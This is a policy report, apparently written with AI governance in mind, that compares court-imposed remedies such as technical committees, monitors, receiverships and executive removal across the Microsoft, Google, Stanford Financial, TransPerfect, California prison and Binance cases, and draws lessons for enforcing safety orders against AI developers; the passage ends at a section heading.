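Microsoft settled with the Justice Department and nine states in November 2001, and Judge Colleen Kollar-Kotelly entered the judgment a year later. Nine other states and the District of Columbia held out for tougher terms but got a similar order.

The judgment was a conduct remedy. Microsoft had to let computer makers install competing software and hide access to Internet Explorer, and it could not punish those that did. It also had to license its communications protocols, the rules that Windows computers used to exchange information with Microsoft's servers. A competitor with good documentation of those rules could build a server that worked as well with Windows as Microsoft's own.

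The technical committee had three members, all experts in software design and programming. The plaintiffs chose one, Microsoft chose another, and those two chose the third. Microsoft paid all three and gave them offices on its premises. They could interview Microsoft's staff, inspect its documents and study its source code.

Anyone could complain to the committee that Microsoft was breaking the judgment. The committee would investigate, meet Microsoft's compliance officer, and tell Microsoft and the plaintiffs what it had concluded and how to fix any problem. It could keep the complainant's name secret. Members had to sign confidentiality agreements, and the plaintiffs could not use the committee's findings as evidence in court. These rules probably helped Microsoft's engineers talk openly, but if Microsoft rejected a finding, the plaintiffs had to prove the same point with other evidence.

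### Years of faulty documentation

The protocol documentation was the committee's biggest problem. Microsoft had to describe many protocols well enough for outsiders to use them, and the first versions were incomplete and often wrong. Committee engineers tested the documents by trying to build working software from them, and found errors faster than Microsoft could correct them. In 2006 the company agreed to rewrite the documentation.

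The judgment was due to expire in November 2007. Microsoft agreed to extend the protocol rules by two years, and in January 2008 Kollar-Kotelly extended most of the remaining provisions to match. More than five years after the judgment, competitors still lacked complete and accurate documentation, so they had never received the full benefit of the order. She said the extension was not a punishment. In April 2009 the parties agreed to a further extension, and the judgment ended on 12 May 2011.

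*Designing the Technical Committee for the United States v. Google Search Antitrust Remedy* (Arnao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) is a set of recommendations from a group convened by the Knight-Georgetown Institute, a technology policy centre. The group attributes the Microsoft committee's success largely to its presence in the company's offices and its power to read code, question employees and test products. The committee also turned broad language in the judgment into benchmarks that engineers could measure.

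The remedy took so long to work that "success" is a generous description. The committee was good at finding faults, but it could not make Microsoft fix them quickly. Some of the delay may have come from the difficulty of the task, and an AI developer ordered to document how its safeguards work could have the same difficulty. A judge could reduce the delay by setting a test for the documents in advance, such as whether an outside engineer can use them to reproduce a result, and suspending a product launch until the documents pass.

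### Google search: why the judge refused to sell Chrome

The Justice Department sued Google on 20 October 2020 over the contracts that made it the default search engine on phones and browsers. Google paid more than $26 billion a year for these positions, according to the Department of Justice's *Final Response Brief and Opening Brief on Cross-Appeal for the United States* (2026). The contracts closed about half the search market to competitors. They also left competitors short of data on what people search for and which results they click, which developers need to improve a search engine.

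Judge Amit Mehta ruled in August 2024 that Google had illegally maintained its monopoly. The government then asked him to make Google sell Chrome, its web browser, and to order the sale of the Android operating system later if the other remedies failed.

Mehta refused both requests on 2 September 2025. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025) states that the plaintiffs "overreached" in seeking assets that Google had not used to impose any illegal restraint. Google broke the law through its contracts with companies such as Apple and Samsung, which selling Chrome would not have changed. Mehta also found that the link between the contracts and Google's monopoly was strong enough to justify other remedies but too weak to justify a sale. He doubted that Chrome could leave Google without becoming a worse product, because it relied on the rest of the company.

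### What he ordered instead

Mehta's final judgment came on 5 December 2025. Its main provisions were:

- **Contracts.** Google may not demand exclusivity, and agreements that make it the default must end after one year.
- **Data.** Google must give qualified competitors a one-time copy of certain information about the web pages in its index. It must also share some data about users' searches at least twice.
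- **Search results.** For five years, qualified competitors can show Google's results while they build their own search engines. In the first year they can do this for up to 40% of their American queries, and the limit then falls.
- **Advertising.** Google must disclose important changes to its auctions for search advertisements.

Google can still pay to be the default, as long as it does not demand exclusivity. Mehta refused the government's request to ban the payments. He accepted that a ban could stimulate competition, but feared that losing the money would do serious, perhaps "crippling", harm to browser makers and others that depended on it.

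### How generative AI changed the case

No witness at the 2023 liability trial described AI chatbots as a near-term threat to search engines. By the remedies hearing in 2025, tens of millions of people were using chatbots to find information, and the government's first witness presented them as potential competitors to Google.

This led Mehta to broaden some remedies. He applied the ban on exclusive deals to Google's Gemini app so that Google could not repeat in AI what it had done in search. AI companies that plan to compete in search can also qualify for Google's data and results.

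But AI also made him less willing to ban Google's payments, because he thought AI companies had more money than existing search engines to compete for default positions. He remained wary of predicting the market, and wrote that gazing into a crystal ball was "not exactly a judge's forte".

The government draws the opposite conclusion from the same facts, arguing that AI has given competitors a rare chance to challenge Google and that Google could use its monopoly profits to end that chance before Mehta reconsiders the payments. Mehta has said he would revisit a ban on them if competition does not recover. His approach is reasonable if the market stays open for several years, but waiting could do serious harm if AI companies' market positions become fixed sooner.

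### The Google search committee

Mehta created a five-member committee for Google and gave it more power than Microsoft's had. The table compares the two committees, and its Google entries come from the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025).

| | Microsoft, 2002 | Google search, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Three | Five |
| Who chooses them | One each by the plaintiffs and Microsoft; those two choose the third | One each by the federal government, a group of states and Google; a majority of those three chooses the other two |
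| Access | Source code, documents, systems and staff | The same, plus algorithms |
| Regular reports to plaintiffs | Every six months | Every three months for three years, then every six months |
| Use of findings in court | Not allowed | Allowed when a plaintiff seeks to enforce the judgment |
| Length of judgment | Five years, extended to eight and a half | Six years, unless extended or ended early |

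The plaintiffs choose two of the committee's first three members and Google chooses one, so the plaintiffs' choices can outvote Google's when the three pick the remaining members. Google can object to a member only for lacking the required expertise or independence. It must also pay the committee's reasonable costs, and failing to pay promptly would violate the judgment.

The complaint process is much like Microsoft's. Google has 30 days to resolve or reject a complaint sent to its compliance officer, who must tell the committee what happened. The committee can investigate complaints itself, and must warn the plaintiffs immediately if it suspects Google of violating or trying to evade the judgment.

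Like a monitor, the committee can only report its concerns, so it depends on governments being willing to enforce the judgment. Its information is confidential and its members may not speak publicly about their work, so the public might never learn of a serious finding if the plaintiffs did nothing about it.

The independence rules could make it hard to recruit AI experts. Unless Mehta allows an exception, committee members cannot have worked for Google or a competitor in the previous six months. They also cannot work for one while they serve or for a year afterwards. The judgment counts companies that offer general-purpose chatbots as competitors, so the rules exclude people who have just left most of the leading AI developers. A committee overseeing one of those developers would need similar protection against conflicts of interest, but many of the people who best understand frontier models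 work for its competitors. Academics and staff of independent testing organisations could fill some of the gap.

The judgment called for all five committee members to be in place by early February 2026. In April, Arnao and colleagues wrote that the committee was still being set up. They recommended that it test Google's systems before approving them, collect performance data regularly and have a predictable annual budget. Drawing on European cases, they warned that Google might adopt designs that met the formal requirements but worked badly. Their advice is sensible, although the contributors include employees of DuckDuckGo and adMarketplace, which could gain from a stronger remedy.

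Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes* reports that in October Google told the court the federal government and states were seeking measures that went beyond the judgment.

### The search appeals

Both sides have appealed. Google filed its notice on 16 January 2026 and asked Mehta to pause some of the remedies during the appeal (Mulholland, writing for Google, *Why we're appealing the DOJ Search distribution case*, 2026). It argues that it won its position with a better product and that "competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws" (quoted in MediaPost, *Google Pushes Court To Scuttle Search Monopoly Verdict*, 2026). If the D.C. Circuit agrees that Google broke no law, it will overturn the remedies too.

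The Justice Department is appealing only the refusal to ban payments, and says in its brief that it is not challenging the decision on Chrome. Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default* reported that other states also asked for a payment ban in a separate brief.

The Department and Google jointly asked for oral argument as early as 9 December, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. The court had not scheduled the argument when the Department filed its brief on 21 October.

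### Google's advertising technology

The second Google case concerns the systems that fill advertising space on other companies' websites. When a page loads, a program called a publisher ad server selects the ad. It can get bids from an exchange, which runs an auction among advertisers. Google owns a leading ad server, DFP, and a leading exchange, AdX, and keeps about a fifth of what advertisers pay through AdX.

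The government sued in January 2023. In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema, in Virginia, ruled that Google had illegally monopolised both markets and tied the two products, so publishers who wanted full access to AdX had to use DFP.

The case for a breakup was stronger here than in search, because the illegal conduct depended on Google owning both AdX and DFP. The government wanted Google to sell AdX within a year and publish the code that makes DFP's final choice of advertisement. If that did not restore competition, Google would have had to sell the rest of DFP. The Justice Department argued that only a structural remedy would keep the court from becoming a central planner for the industry.

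Rijo (2026) reported in *DOJ loses AdX divestiture bid as Brinkema accepts behavioral remedies* that Brinkema rejected all three proposals on 2 September 2026. In her full opinion, unsealed two weeks later, she called divestiture "neither realistic nor needed", according to TechSpot's *A judge ruled Google broke antitrust law*.

*A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech Business* (Montoya, 2026), a critical account of the opinion, gives Brinkema's reasons for refusing a breakup. In her view, a breakup would be complex and take a great deal of work, the government had not secured a buyer, and rules on data sharing and compatibility could achieve the same result. She also agreed with Google that courts do not use divestiture to remedy illegal tying.

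AI influenced this case as well. Brinkema acknowledged that it had changed advertising technology less than search, but thought that "imminent industry disruptions caused by AI" could overtake a long breakup. Digiday reported that she had also worried about timing at trial, because a court would almost certainly suspend a sale during years of appeals.

Montoya fairly objects that potential buyers could not have been expected to commit before examining the business. A buyer has little reason to spend money on a detailed offer before a court orders a sale. A judge could instead order a sale on condition that a suitable buyer appears by a deadline, and impose conduct rules if none does.

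Brinkema's response to Google's record matters more for a noncompliant AI developer. The government had shown that Google kept finding new ways to favour itself after it dropped old ones, and that it had broken remedies imposed by foreign regulators. According to Montoya, Brinkema gave this little weight and held that courts do not order breakups to ensure that a company has no incentive to break the law again. A developer that defied the judge's own order would be in a worse position, but the judge would probably try contempt sanctions or a stronger monitor before a breakup.

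### What the threat of a breakup achieved

Brinkema adopted most of the conduct remedies the two sides proposed. Google must make AdX and DFP work with competing products, including Prebid, a widely used open-source bidding system. It must also share more data and stop its tool for advertisers from favouring its own exchange. The order will last six years, as Google proposed. Montoya describes a court-appointed monitor and a technical committee, while TechSpot describes an internal monitor that Google must appoint.

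According to the Department of Justice (2026), Google's executives repeatedly made new commitments while testifying, and the company added more after the trial. The Department has an interest in presenting the outcome as a victory, but its account is plausible because a company facing a breakup has good reason to offer the judge an easier alternative. State officials suing an AI developer might therefore get stronger conduct terms by asking for a structural remedy, even if they doubted they would win it.

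After the ruling, the Department was still considering its options, and the parties had 30 days to submit a proposed final judgment. Law360's *Daily Mail, Publishers Fight Google's 'Multi-Year Delay'* reports that publishers with their own lawsuits in New York have since argued that Google's appeal should not delay their trial.

Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* reported that American enforcers have failed in all three of their recent attempts to break up large technology companies. The third was the FTC's case against Meta, which the agency lost in 2025 before the judge considered a remedy.

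### How strong must the causal link be?

The government needs less evidence of causation to prove illegal monopolisation than to win a breakup. In the 2001 Microsoft decision, the D.C. Circuit held Microsoft liable because its conduct was reasonably capable of helping to preserve its monopoly. It said a breakup would require clearer evidence that the conduct had contributed significantly to that monopoly. If a company would have dominated the market anyway, an order to stop the illegal conduct may be enough.

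Kollar-Kotelly developed this into a sliding scale in 2002: the more drastic the remedy, the stronger the causal link between the conduct and the monopoly must be. Mehta applied that scale to Google. He found that Google's contracts had "significantly contributed" to its monopoly and that the causal link was stronger than in Microsoft's case. The link was strong enough to support data sharing but not the sale of Chrome, because the contracts were not the only reason for Google's dominance.

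A serious objection to this strict test is that it can reward the companies whose illegal conduct worked best. The earlier a monopolist crushes its competitors, the less anyone can know about what they would have become. The D.C. Circuit accepted this reasoning in 2001 when it set a low bar for liability, but did not extend it to breakups.

The best argument for the sliding scale is that some mistaken remedies do more harm than others. If a judge wrongly bans exclusive contracts, the company can sign new ones when the ban ends. A mistaken breakup is much harder to reverse and may leave customers with worse products. But the scale gives judges little guidance on how much evidence is enough. Mehta found a stronger link than in Microsoft's case and still considered it insufficient.

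Google argued for a stricter rule, under which Mehta would have to calculate how much of its data and revenue came from the illegal contracts before he could take away any of the benefit. Mehta replied that no case required this calculation and that requiring it would conflict with a court's power to undo the effects of a violation. On appeal, Google argues that he excused a lack of findings on causation. The Justice Department answers that he made five pages of such findings and that Google endorsed the sliding scale in the advertising case.

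In its own appeal, the Department relies on a 1961 Supreme Court decision involving the chemical company du Pont to argue that a judge must first identify the remedies that would restore competition, and can consider harm to other businesses only when choosing among them. The American Antitrust Institute, which campaigns for stronger enforcement, is among the many groups that have filed briefs in the appeal. A ruling for the Department would not revive the sale of Chrome, but could make it harder for judges in later cases to reject an effective remedy because of its side effects.

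The test would need adapting for an AI safety case, where the harm is usually not a monopoly. A judge would probably ask whether the part of the company to be sold caused the violation.

### From complaint to working remedy

| Case | Complaint | Remedy | Time | Was it working? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | May 1998 | Judgment in November 2002 | 4 years 6 months | Protocol documentation still needed work in April 2009, almost 11 years after the complaint |
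| Google search | October 2020 | Judgment took effect in February 2026 | 5 years 3 months | The parties were still disputing its requirements in October 2026 |
| Google advertising | January 2023 | Ruling in September 2026 | 3 years 7 months | The ruling still had to be turned into a final judgment |

A breakup would probably have taken longer. *Google adtech monopoly decision prioritizes speed to bolster competition* (Vasant, 2026) noted that separating the advertising business would have taken years, including appeals.

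Even the fastest of these cases took more than three and a half years to reach a remedy, and an AI developer would probably replace its models several times in that period. An order would need to cover later models too, because one limited to the model in the complaint could be obsolete before it took effect. The plaintiff would probably also have to seek a preliminary injunction, a temporary order issued before trial, to deal with any immediate danger.

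## Receivers in charge: Stanford Financial, TransPerfect and California's prison medical system

Microsoft and Google kept their managers throughout those cases, whereas a receiver takes over from the managers, sometimes within days of the complaint. Courts often use receivers to collect and distribute the assets of a failed or fraudulent business. Much more rarely, a court appoints one to run a dangerous organisation until it is safe. California's prison medical system is the best-known example, and it still has a receiver after more than twenty years.

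### Stanford Financial: recovering the money

Stanford Financial Group, a Houston firm, sold certificates of deposit from an Antiguan bank owned by the firm's founder, Allen Stanford. The bank was a Ponzi scheme that paid earlier investors' returns with new investors' money. In February 2009 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) sued, and a federal judge put a Dallas lawyer, Ralph Janvey, in charge as receiver without waiting for a trial. Janvey's lawyers and dozens of federal agents arrived to take control on 17 February. About 18,000 investors had lost $5 billion, according to Curriden, a Texas legal journalist.

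A federal judge deciding whether to appoint a receiver considers whether danger is imminent, whether ordinary legal remedies would be enough, and whether the plaintiff might suffer irreparable harm. These factors appear in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law re Appointment of Receiver* (2005), the decision that created the prison receivership. A Ponzi scheme easily meets this test because investors lose more money every day it operates.

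Janvey did the traditional work of a receiver. He secured what was left of Stanford's assets, sued people and companies that had received investors' money or helped the scheme, and checked and paid investors' claims. He did not try to keep Stanford Financial in business.

Janvey had recovered $2.82 billion by August 2025, according to figures from his report quoted in an investors' petition, *17 Years, Half Our Savings Lost*. Five banks accused of helping Stanford paid $1.6 billion of this to settle before trial, according to FTI Consulting, which worked for the receiver. Investors received $1.65 billion in the first eleven rounds of payments, and a final round of $339 million began in March 2026. Together these payments cover about 40% of the $5 billion investors lost. Fees and expenses came to $575 million, a fifth of the money recovered.

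Investors also waited a long time. The receivership had cost more than $100 million before they received anything, Financial Advisor reported. After twelve years, Janvey had paid out only $443 million (Insurance Journal, 2021). Stanford, who is serving a 110-year prison sentence, caused some of the later delay by challenging $1.345 billion in settlements with three banks, which did not have to pay until his appeals ended.

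The judge tried to control the receiver's costs by holding back 10% to 35% of each bill. In 2025 Janvey and his firms asked for $43 million in supplemental fees, and the judge awarded $14.9 million. They appealed, and the SEC opposed them. The appeal has been ready for a decision since June 2026, according to the Stanford Financial Group Examiner (2026), a lawyer the court appointed to look after investors' interests.

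Stanford's case shows that a court can replace a company's management very quickly. It provides little evidence about whether a receiver can make a company operate safely, because the judge never asked Janvey to do that. A receiver who treated an AI developer the same way would protect its models as valuable property and then sell them, perhaps to a less careful owner.

### TransPerfect: selling a healthy company

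TransPerfect, a translation company, had more than 4,000 employees and $500 million in annual revenue when a Delaware court ordered its sale. Its founders, Elizabeth Elting and Philip Shawe, were joint chief executives and the only two directors. Elting owned half the shares, and Shawe and his mother owned the rest. The founders had fallen out so badly that they could not agree how to run the company, and in May 2014 Elting asked the court to appoint a custodian.

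Delaware's test for appointing a custodian differs from the test for a fraud receiver. Under Section 226 of the state's corporation law, the court can appoint a custodian if shareholders are too divided to elect new directors, or if a split between the directors threatens the business with irreparable injury. Nobody has to prove that the company broke the law. A custodian normally has to continue the business, and may liquidate it only if the court orders it.

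In August 2015 Andre Bouchard, the head of Delaware's Court of Chancery, appointed Robert Pincus, a partner at the law firm Skadden, to plan a sale of TransPerfect. According to A&O Shearman, the sale had to keep the business going and get the best value for shareholders. Until then, Pincus served as a third director and could cast the deciding vote on important matters when the founders, Elting and Shawe, disagreed. Both founders stayed on as chief executives, so Pincus was more of a tie-breaker than a replacement for them.

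Shawe fought the sale in the Delaware Supreme Court, which upheld it in February 2017 with one justice dissenting. The same day, it upheld a $7.1 million sanction against him for misconduct in the lawsuit, according to Elting's lawyers at Kramer Levin. Pincus then ran a sale process from March to November (Fox Rothschild (2018)).

The private equity firm H.I.G. offered the highest headline price, but Pincus chose Shawe. According to Slator, a translation industry publication, he believed Shawe's offer would deliver more money in practice, carry fewer conditions and keep virtually all the employees. Shawe agreed to pay Elting $385 million for her shares. Bouchard approved the deal in February 2018.

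TransPerfect had record revenue of $615 million in 2017, so it cannot have lost many clients during the dispute. The evidence on employees is weaker, because "virtually all" was what Pincus expected Shawe to do, not a later count. The custodianship also gave staff and clients little reason to leave, since the same two founders were running the company and Pincus had no instructions to change how it worked.

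The dispute over the custodian's fees continued after his job ended. TransPerfect had to pay them, and Shawe complained that the court's agents should not have a "blank checkbook". The company, by then incorporated in Nevada, sued there over the bills. TransPerfect says it dropped the suit because Bouchard had ordered Skadden to produce its invoices. The company dropped it before a deadline after which Bouchard could have imposed fines for suing outside Delaware.

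The Delaware Supreme Court upheld Bouchard's fee ruling in 2022 but reversed a contempt order against Shawe, so he was not personally liable for the bills (Delaware Court of Chancery, *In re TransPerfect Global, Inc*, 2023). In June 2024, more than six years after the sale was approved, Bouchard's successor was still dealing with objections to the fees (McCormick, *In re TransPerfect Global, Inc*, 2024).

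Shawe resisted the sale for years and ended up owning the company. That was reasonable in a dispute between two owners, because it ended the deadlock and Elting got a fair price. In a safety case, a sale on the best financial terms could return the company to the person whose conduct had led to the receivership. A judge could prevent this by barring that person from bidding.

### California's prisons: the orders that failed first

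In 2001 prisoners sued California over medical care in its prisons. The state settled the next year with a consent decree, promising to introduce new medical procedures at seven prisons in 2003 and at five more each year after that. In July 2004, the court's experts reported that many of the doctors were seriously deficient. The state then agreed to a second order requiring it to have doctors' competence independently evaluated and to fill key jobs.

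It missed those deadlines too. For example, it had five and a half months to set up a system for checking doctors' credentials, but took nine months just to sign a contract with a firm to design one. In 2005, 80% of the senior management jobs in prison health care were vacant. Judge Thelton Henderson invited the state to draft orders that would help it get around its own bureaucracy, but it did not submit any.

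The strongest evidence came from reviews of prisoners' deaths. Experts examined about 193 deaths, most from a single year, and concluded that 34 were probably preventable. Doctors at the University of California, San Diego then reviewed 23 of those 34 cases and found that serious errors had contributed to the death in 20. In one case, a prison doctor tried to send a man who was probably in shock back to his housing unit over a nurse's objections. The man died of cardiac arrest soon afterwards.

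Henderson found that a prisoner died needlessly every six or seven days on average. One of the experts had derived this figure from an estimate of one to two preventable deaths per prison per year. Across 33 prisons, that would mean a death every five and a half to eleven days, so Henderson's figure is near the high end of the estimated death rate. The state did not dispute his figure, and even the lowest estimate would mean 33 needless deaths a year.

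### When can a judge appoint a receiver to reform an institution?

Henderson applied a test with seven questions, of which the first two carry the most weight:

1. Do the plaintiffs face a grave and immediate threat of harm, or are they already suffering it?
2. Has the court tried all the milder measures, or would they be futile?
3. Would insisting on the existing orders lead only to confrontation and delay?
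4. Do the institution's leaders lack the ability to turn it around within a reasonable time?
5. Have they acted in bad faith?
6. Are they wasting resources?
7. Is a receiver likely to provide a relatively quick and efficient remedy?

A federal law on prison lawsuits also required him to choose the least intrusive remedy that would work. He considered several options besides a receiver. He thought contempt sanctions would cause more delay without fixing anything, because officials admitted that they could not solve the problem. A special master could only give more guidance, and the state had already failed with experts guiding it. Withholding money would hurt the patients. Closing prisons or releasing prisoners would be more drastic than appointing a receiver. The state proposed no alternative and did not oppose the appointment.

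Henderson appointed a receiver without finding that officials had acted in bad faith, so a judge can do this without proof of bad faith. But disobedience alone may not be enough. In *District of Columbia v. Jerry M.* (1999), which Henderson cited, an appeals court reversed the appointment of a receiver because the trial judge had considered only the defendant's history of breaking orders.

This would make it harder to get a receiver for an AI developer that broke a safety order. California's officials wanted to comply, or said they did, but could not. A well-funded developer would more likely be able to comply but choose not to, and large daily fines might persuade it to comply. California's unfair competition statute allows courts to appoint receivers, but a judge would probably still want evidence of an immediate danger and try fines first.

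### What the receiver could do

Henderson appointed Robert Sillen, who took over in April 2006. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Appointing Receiver* (2006) suspended the corrections secretary's authority over medical care and gave it to Sillen. His main powers covered:

- **Staff.** He could hire, fire, discipline and transfer anyone who worked in prison medical care, and renegotiate union contracts.
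- **Money.** He set the medical budget. The state had to pay for all his decisions as well as for his office.
- **Property.** He could buy, sell, lease and repair buildings and equipment.
- **State law.** If a law or contract clearly stood in the way of adequate care and nothing else would work, he could ask the judge to waive it.
- **Access.** He could see any record, visit any prison unannounced and interview staff and prisoners in private. Anyone who obstructed him risked contempt.

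The receiver's power to bypass state law made an early difference to pay. In 2006, the receiver raised pay for medical jobs by between 5% and 64% without the usual union bargaining. Doctors' base pay rose from $150,000 to as much as $300,000, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office (2023), the California legislature's nonpartisan adviser. A monitor could have recommended the same raises, but no one would have been obliged to pay them.

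The legislature still voted on the funding each year and sometimes changed the receiver's proposals, although he could ask the judge to order the money. He also had no power to reduce overcrowding, which a panel of three federal judges found in 2009 to be the main reason for the poor care. The panel ordered the state to bring its prisons down from about 188% of their intended capacity to 137.5%. The Supreme Court upheld the order, and the state has met the limit since February 2015.

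The state's cooperation did not last either. In 2009 the state asked the court to end the receivership. The court refused, and the Ninth Circuit upheld the refusal in 2010 in *Plata v. Schwarzenegger*. J. Clark Kelso had replaced Sillen as receiver in January 2008 and still holds the job.

### Did care improve?

The receivership made prison medicine much better funded and staffed. The table uses the Legislative Analyst's Office's figures, with spending adjusted for inflation.

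| | Before or at the start | 2021–22 |
|---|---|---|
| Total medical spending | $1.3 billion (2005–06) | $3.3 billion |
| Medical spending per prisoner | $7,400 (2005–06) | $32,700 |
| Spending on medicines per prisoner | $1,300 (2004–05) | $3,200 |
| Health care jobs per 100 prisoners | About 3 (2005–06) | About 15 |

Spending per prisoner rose faster than total spending because the number of prisoners fell. Almost none of the increase went to the receiver's own office, which cost about $828,000 in the first four months of 2026. Stanford's receivers and lawyers took a fifth of the money they recovered, but in California nearly all the money went into running the prison medical system.

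The receiver also replaced paper files with electronic health records, set up a central pharmacy and created about 200 senior medical jobs. One prison had previously kept its records in piles in a 30-foot trailer lit only through a hole in the roof.

Evidence on deaths is thinner than evidence on spending. Kelso (2026), in *Notice of Filing of Receiver’s Sixty-Second Tri-Annual Report*, says that overdose deaths fell between 2023 and 2024 and, on preliminary figures, again in 2025. The prisons have greatly expanded addiction treatment since 2019, and in 2024 nobody prescribed monthly injections of the drug buprenorphine died of an overdose. The figures on overdose deaths are encouraging, but they cover only one cause of death and start seventeen years after the receiver took over. Kelso's report has no count of preventable deaths to compare with the 2005 estimate.

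Results from independent inspections are more mixed. The state's inspector general rates medical care at each prison as proficient, adequate or inadequate. In October 2023, seventeen years into the receivership, no prison was rated proficient, 23 were rated adequate and 11 were rated inadequate. Recruitment is also still difficult. In April 2026, 15 of 31 prisons had filled less than three-quarters of their permanent jobs for doctors and similar staff, although contractors and video appointments covered many of the gaps.

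Medical care in California's prisons is probably much better than in 2005, given how bad it was and how much has changed. How much of the improvement needed a receiver is less clear. Lower overcrowding helped, and the state might have achieved a lot on its own if it had been willing to spend the same money. But it had shown no such willingness in three years under court orders, so the receiver deserves credit for getting the money and staff in place.

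### Giving the prisons back

Kelso returns control one prison at a time. He reviews about 25 measures of care, discusses the results with the state and the prisoners' lawyers, and then decides whether the prison can manage without him. He can take control back if care gets worse.

The first prison, Folsom, returned to state control in 2015, nine years after the receivership began. Eighteen more followed by the end of 2018, but then none did until 2022. By June 2026 the state had regained 31 prisons, three of which had since closed, and three others were still under the receiver. In 2023 the receiver, Kelso, still controlled 14 headquarters and statewide functions, including human resources, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office. After he hands over everything, the state must keep care adequate for another year, so the receivership cannot end before June 2027.

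A prison's medical care may not stay adequate after a receiver hands it back to the state. San Quentin returned to state control in 2017, and inspectors rated its medical care inadequate in 2026. Henderson wrote in 2005 that the prison had improved under an earlier lawsuit and then deteriorated badly after the court stepped back. The state's main prison hospital, in Stockton, also received an inadequate rating around the time Kelso returned it in March 2026.

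This resembles Gallo and colleagues' finding that violations rose again after companies' monitors left, although their evidence for this was imprecise. Returning control in stages is a sensible response because the court can see how one part performs before returning the next. The power to reverse a handover is just as useful, as long as someone keeps inspecting.

### Rikers Island: a manager with narrower powers

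American courts have appointed receivers for prisons and jails only about a dozen times since the first one, in Alabama in 1976, according to KFF Health News. Judges have recently appointed them more often. In September 2025, another federal court appointed a separate receiver for California's prison mental health system (Legislative Analyst's Office, 2026).

New York's Rikers Island jails had been under a consent decree with a monitor since 2015. The monitor reported on violence there for years, but the violence continued. In November 2024 Judge Laura Taylor Swain held the city in contempt and found the jails dangerous enough to violate detainees' constitutional rights.

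Six months later, Swain decided to appoint a "remediation manager". She declined to create a receiver with "sweeping powers" and rejected the city's proposal to give its own corrections commissioner more authority, according to Law360. The manager can hire outside experts, and investigate and discipline staff who break policies related to the court's orders. The commissioner still runs everything those orders do not cover, and the manager can delegate powers back to the commissioner (Gothamist's *Judge orders ‘remediation manager’ to oversee Rikers Island jails*).

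In January 2026, Judge Swain chose Nicholas Deml, a former head of Vermont's prisons, to manage the Rikers jails in *Nunez* (Swain, 2026). She later gave him up to seven years to fix them, according to Prison Legal News' *Judge Orders Rikers Manager Must Fix Jail in Seven Years Or Less* (2026). The time limit is a useful change from California's receivership, which has no fixed end date, because it puts pressure on the manager and the city to make progress. However, a city that disliked the manager could try to delay until his time ran out.

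So far the city has been cooperative. Mayor Zohran Mamdani's office said he looked forward to working with Deml. In November 2026 the city published a plan to close Rikers altogether, five years later than the law requires (Lau, 2026, *Rikers Island set to close five years after current legal deadline*). Deml may therefore have to make the old jails safer while the city builds their replacements. It is too early to judge his results.

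Arizona has been less willing to accept a receiver. In February 2026 a federal judge ordered a receivership for medical care in the state's prisons (Clarke, 2026, *Federal Court Places Medical Care in Arizona Prisons Under Receivership*). The receiver was due to take over care for 25,000 prisoners on 19 October, and on 1 October Justice Elena Kagan refused to delay this (Associated Press, 2026, *Supreme Court denies Arizona's bid to delay start of takeover of healthcare*). But about two weeks later a federal appeals court postponed the takeover (Fischer, 2026, *Appeals court postpones takeover of Arizona prisons' health care*). A defendant that fights a receiver can cause long delays even when people's health is at risk.

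### Why a company is different from a prison system

California's receiver could spend whatever adequate care required because the state had to pay and could not go out of business. A private company depends on customers and investors, who may leave when a court replaces its management. If a receiver at an AI developer delayed a profitable model, revenue could fall while the cost of safety work rose. The receiver might then have to choose between releasing the model early and letting the company fail.

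Researchers at an AI company under receivership could resign and join a competitor. The receiver of California's prison medical system was less exposed to departures. Prisoners cannot choose another medical provider. Staff can leave, and California has always had trouble recruiting doctors, but the receiver could double their pay at the state's expense, and no other prison system was trying to hire the whole team.

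Prison doctors also have an established standard to meet. Henderson used the ordinary standard of care for doctors licensed in California, and experts could tell from a patient's file whether a doctor had fallen below it. Safety standards for frontier AI are much less settled, so a receiver would have to decide both what was safe enough and how to achieve it.

Time also matters more for an AI developer than for a prison system. A prison still needs doctors, medicines and good records twenty years after a judge first orders them, but an AI developer's products change much faster. After only three years in receivership, it could have fallen behind competitors that had no receiver.

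A company would be easier to control than a state prison system in some ways. Its receiver would not have to deal with civil service rules or a legislature that votes on the budget every year. A court can also stop a company from selling a dangerous product, while a state has to provide medical care as long as it holds prisoners.

One way to limit the disruption would be to give a receiver control of safety only, much as California's receiver took over medical care but left the prisons to the state. That division caused problems because the receiver could hire and fire only people who worked in medical care, but he still needed the guards to bring patients to their appointments. Before the receivership, guards had sometimes stopped sick prisoners from getting treatment, and many medical staff had thought of the prison warden as their "real boss". A receiver in charge of safety at an AI developer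 would similarly need computing power and engineers from the rest of the company, so the court order would have to require its managers to provide them.

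## Binance, Tesla and the National Rifle Association: removing the person in charge

A judge who thinks a receiver would be too disruptive can instead remove one executive and leave the rest of the company alone. This makes sense if the company broke the law because of its leaders' decisions. But an executive who also owns the company may keep much of their power after losing the job, as happened with Changpeng Zhao, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance.

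### What Binance and Zhao admitted

Zhao launched Binance in 2017, and it quickly became the largest cryptocurrency exchange. More of its customers came from the United States than from any other country, so it had to register with the US Treasury and run controls against money laundering, but it did neither properly. For years anyone could open an account with just an email address, and Binance never reported a suspicious transaction to the Treasury. Between January 2018 and May 2022 it caused more than $898 million in trades between American users and people living in Iran, which broke American sanctions, according to the IRS's *Binance and CEO plead guilty to federal charges in $4 billion resolution* (2023).

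Binance announced in 2019 that it would block American customers, but Zhao and other executives planned to help the most valuable ones open new accounts through offshore companies. He told employees it was "better to ask for forgiveness than permission".

On 21 November 2023 Binance pleaded guilty to conspiracy, running an unlicensed money-transmitting business and violating sanctions. It agreed to pay a $1.8 billion fine and forfeit $2.5 billion, a total of $4.3 billion. Its chief executive, Changpeng Zhao, pleaded guilty to failing to maintain an effective anti-money-laundering programme. He agreed to a $50 million fine, resigned and later served four months in prison.

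### A ban on managing, but not on owning

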